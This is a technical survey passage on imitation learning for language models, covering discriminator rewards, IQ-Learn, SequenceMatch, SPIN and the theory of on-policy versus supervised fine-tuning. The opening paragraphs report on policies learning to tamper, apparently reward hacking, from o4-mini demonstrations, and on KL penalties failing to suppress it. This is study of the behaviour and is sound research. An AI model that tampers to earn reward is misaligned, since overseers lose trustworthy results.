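The policy's 1% tampering rate is lower than imitation should produce, since 10% of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, contained tampering. If the expert tampers 10% of the time and the policy 1%, an ideal discriminator gives tampered responses a $D$ of 0.91 and honest ones 0.48, which would push the policy back towards tampering. One likely reason it didn't is that the store of old responses kept tampered ones from around step 30 among the negative examples long after the policy had stopped producing them.

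A KL penalty that keeps the policy near the SFT model did not give the same protection in *Right in the Right Way*, where tampering stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tried. According to the paper, this is because a tampered response can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so tampering barely increases a token-level penalty. The strengths tried were also very low. If the SFT model tampers 2% of the time, a policy that always tampers has a KL divergence of about 3.9 from it. At the strongest setting, $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is only 0.04, while tampering raises the reward from about 0.2 to 1. A penalty large enough to outweigh this gain would also slow honest learning.

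### Matching one attribute by counting

The narrowest feature map keeps a single attribute, which makes the discriminator unnecessary. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) matches one attribute with a few possible values, such as the language of an answer, to proportions that the developer specifies. An imitator could instead get those proportions by counting the demonstrations.

GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, so the policy's proportions can also be estimated by counting. Suppose the target is 20% for each of five languages, and a group of 16 responses contains eight in English and one in Hindi. The simplest reward is the target share minus the observed share, which gives −0.30 to each English response and about +0.14 to the Hindi one. The forward-KL reward is the target share divided by the observed share, minus 1. This gives −0.6 and +2.2, a much stronger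 push towards the rare language. Kulkarni and colleagues show that their Jensen–Shannon reward equals GAIL's reward under an ideal discriminator, apart from a constant and a factor of two.

They trained a 4B Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems in five languages and programming problems in five programming languages, combining the attribute reward with a reward for correct answers. When trained for correctness alone, the model drifted to Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, to Spanish on the other, and back to Python on the programming problems. With the attribute reward, the mix of languages on the mathematics problems was very close to even, with typical Jensen–Shannon divergences below 0.01.

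A harder target excluded two of the five languages. The reverse-KL reward matched this target best on all three datasets. On programming, divergence from the target was 0.006 with this reward, compared with 0.095 for the simple difference in shares. Controlling the mix lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 points compared with training for correctness alone. Some of that loss is unavoidable when the target excludes Python and C++, the languages the model programs in best.

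In some runs, a language that should have had a share of the responses fell below 2% and didn't recover. At 2%, a language is missing from about 72% of groups of 16, and a response that the policy never samples can't earn a reward. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore began with SFT on all five languages, because the untrained model answered almost entirely in English or Python. The same limit applies to a discriminator's reward, whatever features the discriminator compares. SFT avoids this limit because it raises the probability of a demonstrated response even if the policy would never have sampled it.

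## Imitation without a separate discriminator

Counting can replace a discriminator only when a developer wants to match a single attribute. To match whole responses, developers can use the language model itself, which can compute the probability of any text, including the expert's. Inverse soft Q-learning makes the model's logits represent both the policy and the reward. Self-play methods train the model to raise the probability of the expert's responses relative to its own. Neither approach trains a second network alongside the policy.

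### One function for the reward and the policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, started from the same problem as GAIL, which is to find a reward under which the expert falls as little short of the best policy as possible. For any given reward, the best policy has a known form. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward, later entropy bonuses included, that this policy can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. (The capital $Q$ is standard notation and has nothing to do with the policy $q$.) Then

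$$q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $V(s)$ is the most that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. $Q(s,a)$ is made up of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state $s'$, so we can recover the reward by subtraction:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$$

(If transitions are random, $V(s')$ stands for an average over next states.) Each $Q$ therefore determines one reward and the best policy for it. GAIL alternates between training a reward and training a policy, while IQ-Learn only has to find $Q$.

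The inner maximum in GAIL's problem, which took reinforcement learning to find, is now simply the value of the initial state $s_0$, so the problem becomes

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]-\psi(r)$$

The first term is the expert's total reward, and $\psi$ is the penalty on the reward function, as in GAIL. Garg and colleagues proved that the objective is concave in $Q$, so it has a single maximum. That guarantee doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network that represents $Q$.

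The penalty still determines the divergence. With $\psi(r)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[r^2]$, where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty, the reward that best separates the expert from a given policy is

$$r=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\left(1-\frac{\rho_q}{\rho_p}\right)$$

The reward is positive where the policy goes less often than the expert and negative where the policy goes more often. The corresponding divergence is chi-squared, the average of $(\rho_q/\rho_p-1)^2$ over the expert's distribution. So the method still depends on the density ratio that a discriminator would estimate, but $Q$ represents that ratio instead.

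In simulated control, the change helped a great deal. With a single demonstration of the Humanoid task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. The gap was small on Hopper, an easier task, where IQ-Learn scored 3,546 and GAIL scored 3,253.

### Logits as values

A language model already has the required form, since it outputs a logit for every token and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by the same formula that turns $Q$ into a policy. We can therefore treat the logits as $Q$. However, adding the same number to every logit at a given prefix changes $V$ but not the probabilities, so ordinary training leaves $V$ arbitrary.

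For text we can also eliminate the initial value. If $V$ is zero after the end token, the terms below cancel along any response to the prompt $x$ until only the first value is left:

$$V(x)=\sum_t\gamma^t\big[V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Evaluating this sum along the expert's responses and substituting it for $V(s_0)$ gives a loss that needs no samples from the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[-\log q(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(\log q(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

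The first term is the SFT loss, with less weight on later tokens if $\gamma$ is below 1. The second is the squared reward, which researchers call a temporal-difference penalty because it compares the values of successive states. Garg and colleagues had already derived this offline form for control tasks.

For example, suppose the expert gives the one-token answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. The penalty is zero only if $\log q$ is the same for both answers, so it pulls their probabilities closer together. With $\lambda=0.1$ the best policy gives A 67% of the time, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it gives A 61%. A third answer that the expert never gives still gets no probability. An ordinary entropy bonus would also bring the probabilities of A and B closer together, but it would give the third answer some probability too.

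The example needs two demonstrations for the same prompt. With only one, the network could make the penalty zero for any policy by shifting the logits at each prefix, and the loss would reduce to SFT. Most datasets have one response per prompt, so any benefit in practice must arise because the network can't choose those shifts freely, for instance because similar prompts share parameters.

### SequenceMatch and the backspace

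*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) applied IQ-Learn to language models to reduce compounding error by having the model learn from its own text as well as the expert's. The sum for $V(x)$ has the same value along any response, so evaluating it on the model's text would teach the model nothing on average. The loss therefore also penalises the squared reward on the model's own text.

That addition changes the divergence to the chi-squared divergence between the expert and an even mixture of expert and policy. This is half the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is connected to the average of $D$. For a given policy, the reward that best separates expert from policy is proportional to $2D-1$, where $D$ is the ideal discriminator's output. This reward is bounded, whereas the earlier one has no lower limit in places where the expert rarely goes.

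The other new feature was a backspace action that deletes the last token. It lets the model return to an earlier state, which a normal language model can't do because every token it writes stays in the context. The expert's texts contain no deletions, so Cundy and Ermon occasionally inserted a wrong token followed by a backspace into them. They also worked out how to mask the deleted tokens so that a transformer could still process each text in one pass.

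The SequenceMatch paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, starting with likelihood training and gradually shifting weight to the SequenceMatch loss. Likelihood still had a fifth of the weight at the end. One test used 5,000 training questions on addition and subtraction in various number bases. SequenceMatch was more accurate than plain likelihood training and than likelihood training on the same data with inserted errors. When SequenceMatch was trained without inserted errors, the improvement was small because the model had no examples of when to delete.

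Cundy and Ermon also gave the trained model four partly written answers containing incorrect digits, and it deleted those digits each time. They count three of the four final answers as correct, but only two of the answers they print match the true ones.

The second test was to continue web texts. The MAUVE score compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of human ones, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

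| Training | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| Likelihood with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| Likelihood with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

The backspace alone didn't help, so the gain on web text probably comes from the loss. That gain is also barely distinguishable from that of a simple repetition penalty.

### Likelihood training with a penalty

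Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the backspace and, in most experiments, the sampling. Their version uses the offline loss above, which they presented as an extension of SFT that a developer can introduce gradually by raising $\lambda$ from zero. The Google DeepMind team trained T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of PaLM 2. The tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and translating from English to German.

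Accuracy improved slightly on most tasks, and response variety improved more. Wulfmeier and colleagues varied the sampling temperature for the PaLM 2 models, so the comparison avoids the weakness that Caccia and colleagues found in early text GANs. IQ-Learn did better mainly at low temperatures, and likelihood training matched it in part of the lower-accuracy range. Adding an entropy bonus to likelihood training also increased variety, but with a much greater loss of accuracy. This fits the three-answer example, in which the bonus raises the probability of answers that the expert never gives.

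The exact penalty strength mattered little in the translation results. Likelihood training scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, while training with the penalty scored between 33.7 and 35.7 at the seven strengths from 0.05 to 1. Likelihood training was overfitting on this task. On small subsets of the news data, it also got worse as training went on, while IQ-Learn didn't. So the penalty acts at least partly as ordinary regularisation.

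The costs, in milliseconds per training step, were:

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Offline IQ-Learn | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL, without sampling | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling one batch | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

For the largest model, offline IQ-Learn took about 30% longer than likelihood training. Online IQ-Learn and GAIL took roughly three times as long as likelihood training because they also have to sample from the model. In a comparison on GSM8K, online samples made responses more varied but hardly more accurate.

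Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a toy problem in which an agent sometimes slips off its path. When the agent could return to it, online training raised its success rate by more than 11%. When it couldn't, online and offline training worked about equally well. Text resembles the second case because a wrong token stays in the context. But a model can also write that it has made a mistake and start again, which the toy problem leaves out.

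GAIL was the hardest method to train. With T5, it had to start from a likelihood-trained model, and with PaLM 2, the researchers struggled to stabilise it at all. When each token received a positive reward, its news summaries often ran to the maximum length unless the researchers added the likelihood loss to the policy's training.

Both studies used models that are now old and small. Their idea that a model's logits already contain a reward has lasted best, but later work went in other directions. Reasoning models can correct a mistake by writing out a new attempt, so they don't need a backspace. RARO's Countdown policy, for example, gives up on one expression and tries the next. GAD and RARO returned to separate discriminators, but used large pretrained models and GRPO instead of the setups that had made GAIL fragile.

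### The reward implied by SFT

If $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the IQ-Learn loss equals the SFT loss. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) takes this to mean that SFT learns a reward for every token as well as a policy. As in CoPT-AIL, a token's log-probability equals its reward plus a difference in values, so the paper uses the log-probability as a reward.

That identity is correct but gives little information about SFT, because any policy, even one with random weights, is optimal when the reward is its own log-probabilities plus an entropy bonus. Training on the SFT model's log-probabilities with that bonus would just return the SFT model.

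Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy's occupancy measure. That proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, but the equivalence with SFT assumes there is no penalty, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reward they extract from SFT.

Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, uses a different reward:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log q_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log q_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

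Here $q_{\text{half}}$ is a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. Subtracting its log-probabilities counters the bias of raw log-probabilities towards short responses. Training starts from the SFT model, samples one response per prompt, and reinforces each token by the sum of the rewards from that token on.

The subtraction also changes the goal. Suppose the expert gives answer A 70% of the time and B otherwise, the half-trained model gives A 60% of the time, and the final SFT model matches the expert at 70%. The reward is then positive for A and negative for B, so training moves the policy away from the expert. Under a KL penalty towards the SFT model with $\beta=1$, the policy would end up giving A 78% of the time. Li and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.00001, which restrains the policy much less. Their reward exaggerates the changes made in the second half of SFT, much as Sun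 and van der Schaar's ratio between a model after and before SFT exaggerates the changes made by all of SFT.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public collection of responses written by language models. GPT-4o preferred the resulting responses to the SFT model's in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three sets of prompts. Li and colleagues don't adjust these rates for length, and language-model judges tend to prefer longer responses.

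### Contrasting the expert with the policy's own responses

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) replaces the discriminator with the ratio between the probabilities that two versions of the policy assign to a response. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) train in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy $q_t$ answers every training prompt once. The new policy $q$ then learns from pairs of responses, one from the expert and one from $q_t$, with the expert's always counted as preferred. Training uses the DPO loss with $q_t$ as the frozen model, so a response's score is $\beta\log(q/q_t)$. The new policy writes the responses for the next round. SODA, the lower-compute alternative to GAD, uses the same loss with a different frozen model and is close to a single round of SPIN.

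Suppose the expert answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the policy answers A 20% of the time and B 80%. If they answer independently, the expert says A and the policy says B in 64% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 4%. The remaining 32% contain the same answer twice and have no effect. A therefore wins 16 times as often as it loses, and the loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of A equals $\log 16\approx2.77$.

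With $\beta=2$, the log-odds rise by 1.39, from −1.39 to 0, so the new policy gives A half the time. The next round takes it to 67% and the one after that to 74%. In general,

$$q_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;q_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the policy also answers A 80% of the time, the expert answers A and the policy answers B in 16% of pairs, and the reverse happens in another 16%. The two groups cancel, the ratio $p/q_t$ is 1 for both answers, and the update does not change the policy.

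Chen and colleagues say that the process converges to this point naturally, but whether it does depends on $\beta$. Each ideal round multiplies the gap in log-odds between the policy and the expert by $1-1/\beta$. With $\beta=2$ the gap halves each round. With $\beta=0.5$ the policy alternates indefinitely between 20% and 98%, and with any smaller value it overshoots further each time. At $\beta=0.1$, the setting SODA uses, the first round would make A almost certain. Real runs can be stable with a small $\beta$ because a short training run stops well before the ideal update. However, the proof that a match is a resting point doesn't show that training reaches it.

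At the start of each SPIN round, the average update is $\beta/2$ times the SFT update. This is because the new policy equals the old one, and the average gradient of the log-probability over the policy's own responses is zero. The two methods diverge only later in the round, when SPIN puts less weight on pairs of one demonstration and one generated response that the policy already separates. With a finite sample, subtracting the gradient on the policy's own responses also cancels the contribution of features that both texts share, such as common phrases.

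In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on 200,000 conversations, and reused 50,000 of them. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second added 1.3, and later gains shrank towards zero. More SFT on the same data added less than a point. OpenAI's models had generated the conversations, so the expert was a stronger model, although the paper calls the data human-annotated. After one round, SPIN matched DPO trained on about 62,000 additional preference pairs, and after two it scored higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how much this method can improve a model.

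Xiao and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 with generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL), which estimates the density ratio between the expert and the policy using any of several classification losses. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not affect SPIN's comparison of pairs, but a classifier of single responses has to get that constant right too.

The same group's direct imitation learning (DIL), published at ICLR in 2025, applies the idea to preference data. Its underlying result, as Li and colleagues summarise it, is that reinforcement learning from human feedback implicitly imitates the distribution of the preferred responses. The Bradley–Terry loss suggests why. If preferred and rejected responses were independent samples from two distributions, the reward that minimises this loss would be the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred distribution to the rejected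 one. A policy that started from the rejected distribution and trained on that reward with $\beta=1$ would end at the preferred one. DIL needs labelled pairs, so it doesn't help a developer who has only demonstrations.

Li and colleagues compared SPIN and GSIL with their own method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, on the same demonstrations. The table shows percentage win rates against the SFT model on the AlpacaEval prompts. The two columns on the right show results for variants of Dense-Path REINFORCE.

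| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Dense-Path REINFORCE | One reward per response | No half-trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2 | 58.1 | 60.6 | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.5 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.6 | 60.3 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

Dense-Path REINFORCE had the highest win rate for every model on all three sets of prompts, though most of its individual leads over GSIL are small enough to be due to chance. Without the half-trained checkpoint, the method was no better than SFT. Its gains therefore came from exaggerating SFT's changes, and the log-probability that the theory identifies as a reward did not help on its own. Neither paper compares these methods with GAD, though RARO did outperform an iterative form of preference training on reasoning tasks.

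### What a developer saves and gives up

The methods differ most in what they keep in memory and how often they sample.

| Method | Networks besides the policy | Responses sampled from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, offline IQ-Learn | none | none |
| SPIN | frozen previous policy | one per prompt each round |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | two frozen SFT checkpoints | one per prompt, throughout training |
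| GAD | discriminator in training, frozen starting model | eight per prompt, throughout adversarial training |

A frozen network takes less memory than one in training because it needs no gradients or optimiser state. SPIN can also compute the old policy's probabilities in advance and then remove the old policy from memory.

Offline IQ-Learn and SPIN are also easier to run because they train on fixed data with an ordinary loss and avoid the noise of policy gradients. Dense-Path REINFORCE uses policy gradients with a fixed reward, so it runs the same risk as a frozen discriminator. In the GAD experiment, a frozen discriminator led the policy to write responses four times as long as the expert's. SPIN updates its comparison once per round, so a fault that appears during a round is not penalized until the next one.

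Without a separate discriminator, developers cannot choose its size independently of the policy's. In RAL, a 32-billion-parameter discriminator trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy far better than one of the policy's own size did. In SPIN, the policy scores its own responses, so a small policy scores them less well. Developers also cannot restrict what the score depends on. PARED could drop length from its features, and VARL could hide everything except a story's outline, but a ratio of probabilities depends on every token.

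The rewards are also harder to reuse. RARO's discriminator could pick the best of 16 answers after training, and PARED's weights showed that length drove the reward. IQ-Learn's reward can in principle score any text, and Wulfmeier and colleagues tested how informative it was. For the online version of IQ-Learn, the rank correlation between a response's total reward and its quality score was 0.64 on Reddit summaries, 0.43 on translation and 0.17 on mathematics. A likelihood-trained model's correlations were all close to zero, but this is a weak baseline because the model's $V$ is arbitrary. Its plain log-probabilities would have been a fairer comparison. Garg and colleagues warn that in control tasks the recovered reward also depends on the environment's dynamics, which makes it hard to transfer. This matters less for text because its dynamics never change.

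The lack of a discriminator is most limiting when a model must learn to reason from reference answers. SPIN and IQ-Learn both need the probability of the expert's answer, which is intractable to compute when the model reasons before answering. Without the expert's reasoning traces, these methods can only train the model to answer immediately, as SFT does.

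## When training on the model's own responses beats supervised fine-tuning

Training on the policy's own responses takes more compute than SFT, and in experiments so far the results have ranged from much better than SFT to worse. The oldest explanation for a benefit is compounding error, which implies that the benefit should grow with response length. In newer theory, the benefit depends more on whether the expert's responses are easier to judge than to write, and on whether the policy could reproduce them at all.

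### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a policy picks the wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states, its total reward over $H$ steps, each worth up to 1, can fall short of the expert's by an amount proportional to $\epsilon H^2$. DAgger reduces this to $\epsilon\mu H$ by querying the expert. Here $\mu$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

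For example, say a policy makes a mistake once in 1,000 tokens, and each good token is worth 1. The table shows the average loss in two cases, one where everything after the first mistake is worthless and one where each mistake spoils only three tokens.

| Response length | No recovery | Recovery after three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 3 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens nearly quadruples the loss without recovery, but only doubles it with recovery. The bound assumes a fixed error rate per token, so it doesn't determine how many demonstrations a policy needs to reach that rate, or whether longer responses require more.

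### When likelihood training avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, answered that question by looking at whole responses. A per-token error rate of 0.1% in 100-token responses could mean one mistake in every tenth response, or one response in a thousand that is wrong throughout. Mistakes compound when they are scattered across responses, as in the first case. The SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the complete response, so keeping it low limits how often a response contains any mistake.

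Suppose the expert has one fixed response to each prompt. Until the policy first departs from that response, the two have written the same text. The probability of a departure is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's text or the policy's, and the move from training to use adds no further error. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the policy loses at most $R$ times that probability. Foster and colleagues show that with $n$ demonstrations the shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

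$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the model could become, and $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much information it takes to single one out. Length doesn't appear in this formula, but it can still enter through $R$ or $\Pi$.

The total reward must not grow with length. Text tasks usually meet this condition, because a mathematics answer is right or wrong however long the working is, and a judge's rating has a fixed scale. If every token could earn its own reward, $R$ would equal $H$ and the bound would grow linearly, which is still slower than quadratic growth.

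The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. But a longer task may need a more complex policy. Foster and colleagues trained a tiny GPT-2 network to close open brackets in the right order, then trained a second network of the same design to imitate it. For a given number of demonstrations, the imitator did worse on longer sequences. They attribute this to the expert being more complex for longer sequences, where its weights were larger, a rough sign of complexity. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the expert stayed the same, lengthening the episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not make the imitator worse.

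Text often doesn't meet the condition of one fixed response, because human writers vary and models sample their tokens. The shortfall may then shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it would take four times as many demonstrations. The size of the $1/\sqrt n$ term depends on how much the expert's reward varies. An expert who solves 95% of problems has a reward variance below 0.05, which makes the term less than half as large as it would be for an expert who solves 50%. The term stays small if nearly all of the expert's answers are right, even if their wording varies widely.

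The remaining condition is realizability, which requires the expert to be one of the policies in $\Pi$. A model with 3 billion parameters can hardly reproduce GPT-5-Chat, and nobody knows whether any model can reproduce a particular human writer. Foster and colleagues have a version of the bound for experts outside $\Pi$, but it adds the chi-squared divergence between the expert's whole responses and those of the closest policy in $\Pi$. If that divergence is 0.01 for each token, it compounds to about 144 over a 500-token response, which makes the bound useless for a reward between 0 and 1.

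When all the conditions hold, no interactive method can improve on this guarantee for every problem, even if the expert can easily correct mistakes. Interactive methods can still do better on particular problems. In one two-step example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action repairs any wrong first choice. SFT has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair.

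### When judging is easier than writing

A two-stage method trains a reward model on a dataset, then trains the policy on that reward. It's not obvious why this should ever beat training the policy on the data directly, because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the dataset, and responses sampled from the policy add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two-stage method ends at the same policy as direct likelihood training if the possible rewards are exactly the sums of token log-probabilities that some policy could produce, and training reaches the optimum in both stages.

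Their experiments nevertheless showed a gap between offline and online training. They trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, to summarise Reddit posts using pairs of summaries in which people had marked the one they preferred. The offline version applied DPO to these pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy and applied DPO, with the same settings, to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points above the offline version's as the amount of data varied.

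The gap also appears outside summarization and with methods other than DPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that online training with either DPO or GRPO strongly outperformed offline training on mathematics and instruction following. Semi-online training, which refreshes the policy's samples only occasionally, did about as well as fully online training, so the benefit doesn't seem to require fresh responses at every step.

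Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. More optimisation couldn't account for it, because the online version won with the same number of training steps. Extra samples didn't seem to make the optimisation easier either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely raised the win rate. But a reward model that scored whole summaries consistently predicted held-out human preferences better than one that added up token log-probabilities, although both started from the same network and used the same data.

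They conclude that the reward is often simpler than the policy that earns it. A reward for rhyming only has to compare the ends of two lines, but a poet has to choose words early in the second line that leave room for a rhyme. The same holds for a policy's logits, which IQ-Learn treats as values. For a reward $r(y)$ on complete responses and an entropy bonus, the value of writing token $a$ after the text $s$ is

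$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ starting with }s,a}e^{r(y)}$$

The policy's probability for each next token depends on a sum over every way the response could continue, so the reward can be a simpler function than the policy. If a network learns simple functions from fewer examples, it may learn the reward correctly from too little data to determine the policy. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This advantage over supervised fine-tuning should disappear with unlimited data.

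This explanation makes a testable prediction, which is that the gap should close when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- They limited the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. Online training then raised the win rate by about one point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. To judge a summary by this measure, a model would have to know the reference, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement.

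The two-word test is weak by itself, because shortening the response would also remove any compounding error. The ROUGE-L summaries weren't limited to two words, so a gap should appear there if compounding error is the cause, but not if the simplicity of the reward is. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports the explanation based on the reward's simplicity.

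In adversarial imitation, the discriminator serves as the reward model, so by the same reasoning the method should help most on tasks with a simple criterion. But a criterion that is simple to state can still be hard to learn from examples, as it was for RAL's small discriminators on Countdown-Code. Swamy and colleagues also experimented only with preferences, though they say the argument applies to demonstrations too, where the rejected responses come from the policy itself and change as it learns.

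### Experts that the policy cannot represent

The theory of Foster and colleagues doesn't cover cases where realizability fails. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that most of the advantage of on-policy training comes from these cases. To separate this effect from compounding error, they treat a whole response as a single action, so the horizon is 1 and errors can't compound.

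Let $q^*$ be the best policy that the model can represent. Zhang and colleagues measure how rarely the expert demonstrates its responses by

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{q^*(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

If the expert is optimal and the model can represent it, then $q^*$ can equal $p$ and $C$ is 1. If it can't, $C$ can be arbitrarily large. They prove that for any method that learns from $N$ demonstrations alone, there is a problem on which its expected reward falls short of the maximum by at least a constant times

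$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

This holds even though the expert in that problem is perfect and some policy in $\Pi$ is perfect too.

The proof uses prompts with three possible answers. Answer 1 is always right, but the policy can't give it. Only one of answers 2 and 3 is right, and the policy has to learn which. Suppose the expert gives answer 1 in 99.9% of its demonstrations and the other right answer in 0.1%, so that $C$ is 1,000. After 100 demonstrations for a prompt, there is only about a 10% chance that the right answer the policy can give has appeared. A developer who can look up the expert's probabilities needs just one query. If the policy gives answer 2, the expert's probability for it is 0.1% if it's right and zero if it's wrong.

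When the expert supplies only text, the theorem limits adversarial imitation as well as SFT, because sampling from the policy gives no information about which answers the expert would give. A discriminator that has not seen answers 2 and 3 in the demonstrations would reject both. It can help only by generalising, for instance if its pretraining lets it recognise that answer 2 makes the same point as answer 1 in simpler words. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument for using an expert's probabilities than for training a discriminator.

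Access to probabilities isn't enough either, because the expert's preferences must also agree with the reward among the responses that the policy can produce. Zhang and colleagues split the expert's log-probability into a multiple of the reward, $\alpha r$, and a remainder for the expert's other preferences, such as brevity. If a policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best imitation score, and the remainder can add at most $\delta$ to the policy's score relative to $q^*$, then the policy's reward is at most $(\epsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below that of $q^*$.

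They illustrate this with an expert that scatters points around (−2, 2) in a plane and earns a reward when the second coordinate is positive. One policy must keep the average of its first coordinate at 0. The closest it can get to the expert is an average of (0, 2), where it earns the reward 97.7% of the time. Another policy must keep its two averages equal, so it ends at an average of (0, 0) and earns the reward half the time. The example shows when an imperfect imitator does well, but it doesn't favour on-policy training, because the forward and reverse KL lead to the same point with these distributions and SFT would end there too.

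### Testing the role of realizability

Zhang and colleagues needed an expert that the policy could certainly represent, so they trained a model with GRPO and used the result as the expert for the original model. On Countdown, GSM8K and a harder set of mathematics problems, SFT on the expert's responses matched the expert. On-policy distillation, which trains on the policy's responses using the expert's token probabilities, was neither more accurate nor faster. The models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They wrote out their reasoning, so errors had plenty of opportunity to compound.

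SFT on other experts performed much worse. For GSM8K, the expert was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The policy trained on DeepSeek's responses also lost more of its other abilities than the policy trained on responses from its own GRPO-trained version.

These results are good evidence that response length alone doesn't make SFT perform poorly, but weaker evidence that realizability is the deciding factor. An expert made from the policy itself is also close to it from the start, and no experiment used an expert that the policy could represent but that wrote very differently. On Countdown, the unrepresentable expert was a set of correct solutions, so the policy may have done poorly mainly because the solutions didn't show the working. The comparison also left out on-policy distillation from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so it doesn't show whether that method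 closes the gap that SFT leaves.

SFT can also work when the policy can't fully imitate the expert. DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the reasoning of its R1 model, which has over 80 times as many parameters. According to Zhang and colleagues, the small model's responses differ greatly from R1's in length and in how often they contain words such as "wait", but its accuracy on competition problems is only 5.5 points lower than R1's.

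### Distillation with the expert's token probabilities

When developers have the expert's weights, they can test on-policy imitation without the errors of a learned discriminator. Two methods from 2024 established the approach for language models. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises the reverse KL, and generalised knowledge distillation, by Agarwal and colleagues, lets the developer choose the divergence and the share of responses that the policy writes. In the most common version today, the policy writes a response and each token earns the reward

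$$r_t=\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The sum of these rewards over the response is $\log(p/q)$, the logit of an ideal discriminator. GAD's discriminator can only estimate that total and doesn't divide it among the tokens. SFT is the off-policy counterpart. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that ordinary distillation on the expert's texts becomes SFT when one sampled token replaces the expert's full distribution.

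*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evaluating only the sampled token as the lightest and most widely used version of on-policy distillation. The alternative, comparing the teacher's and student's distributions over many possible tokens at each position, gives a less noisy signal.

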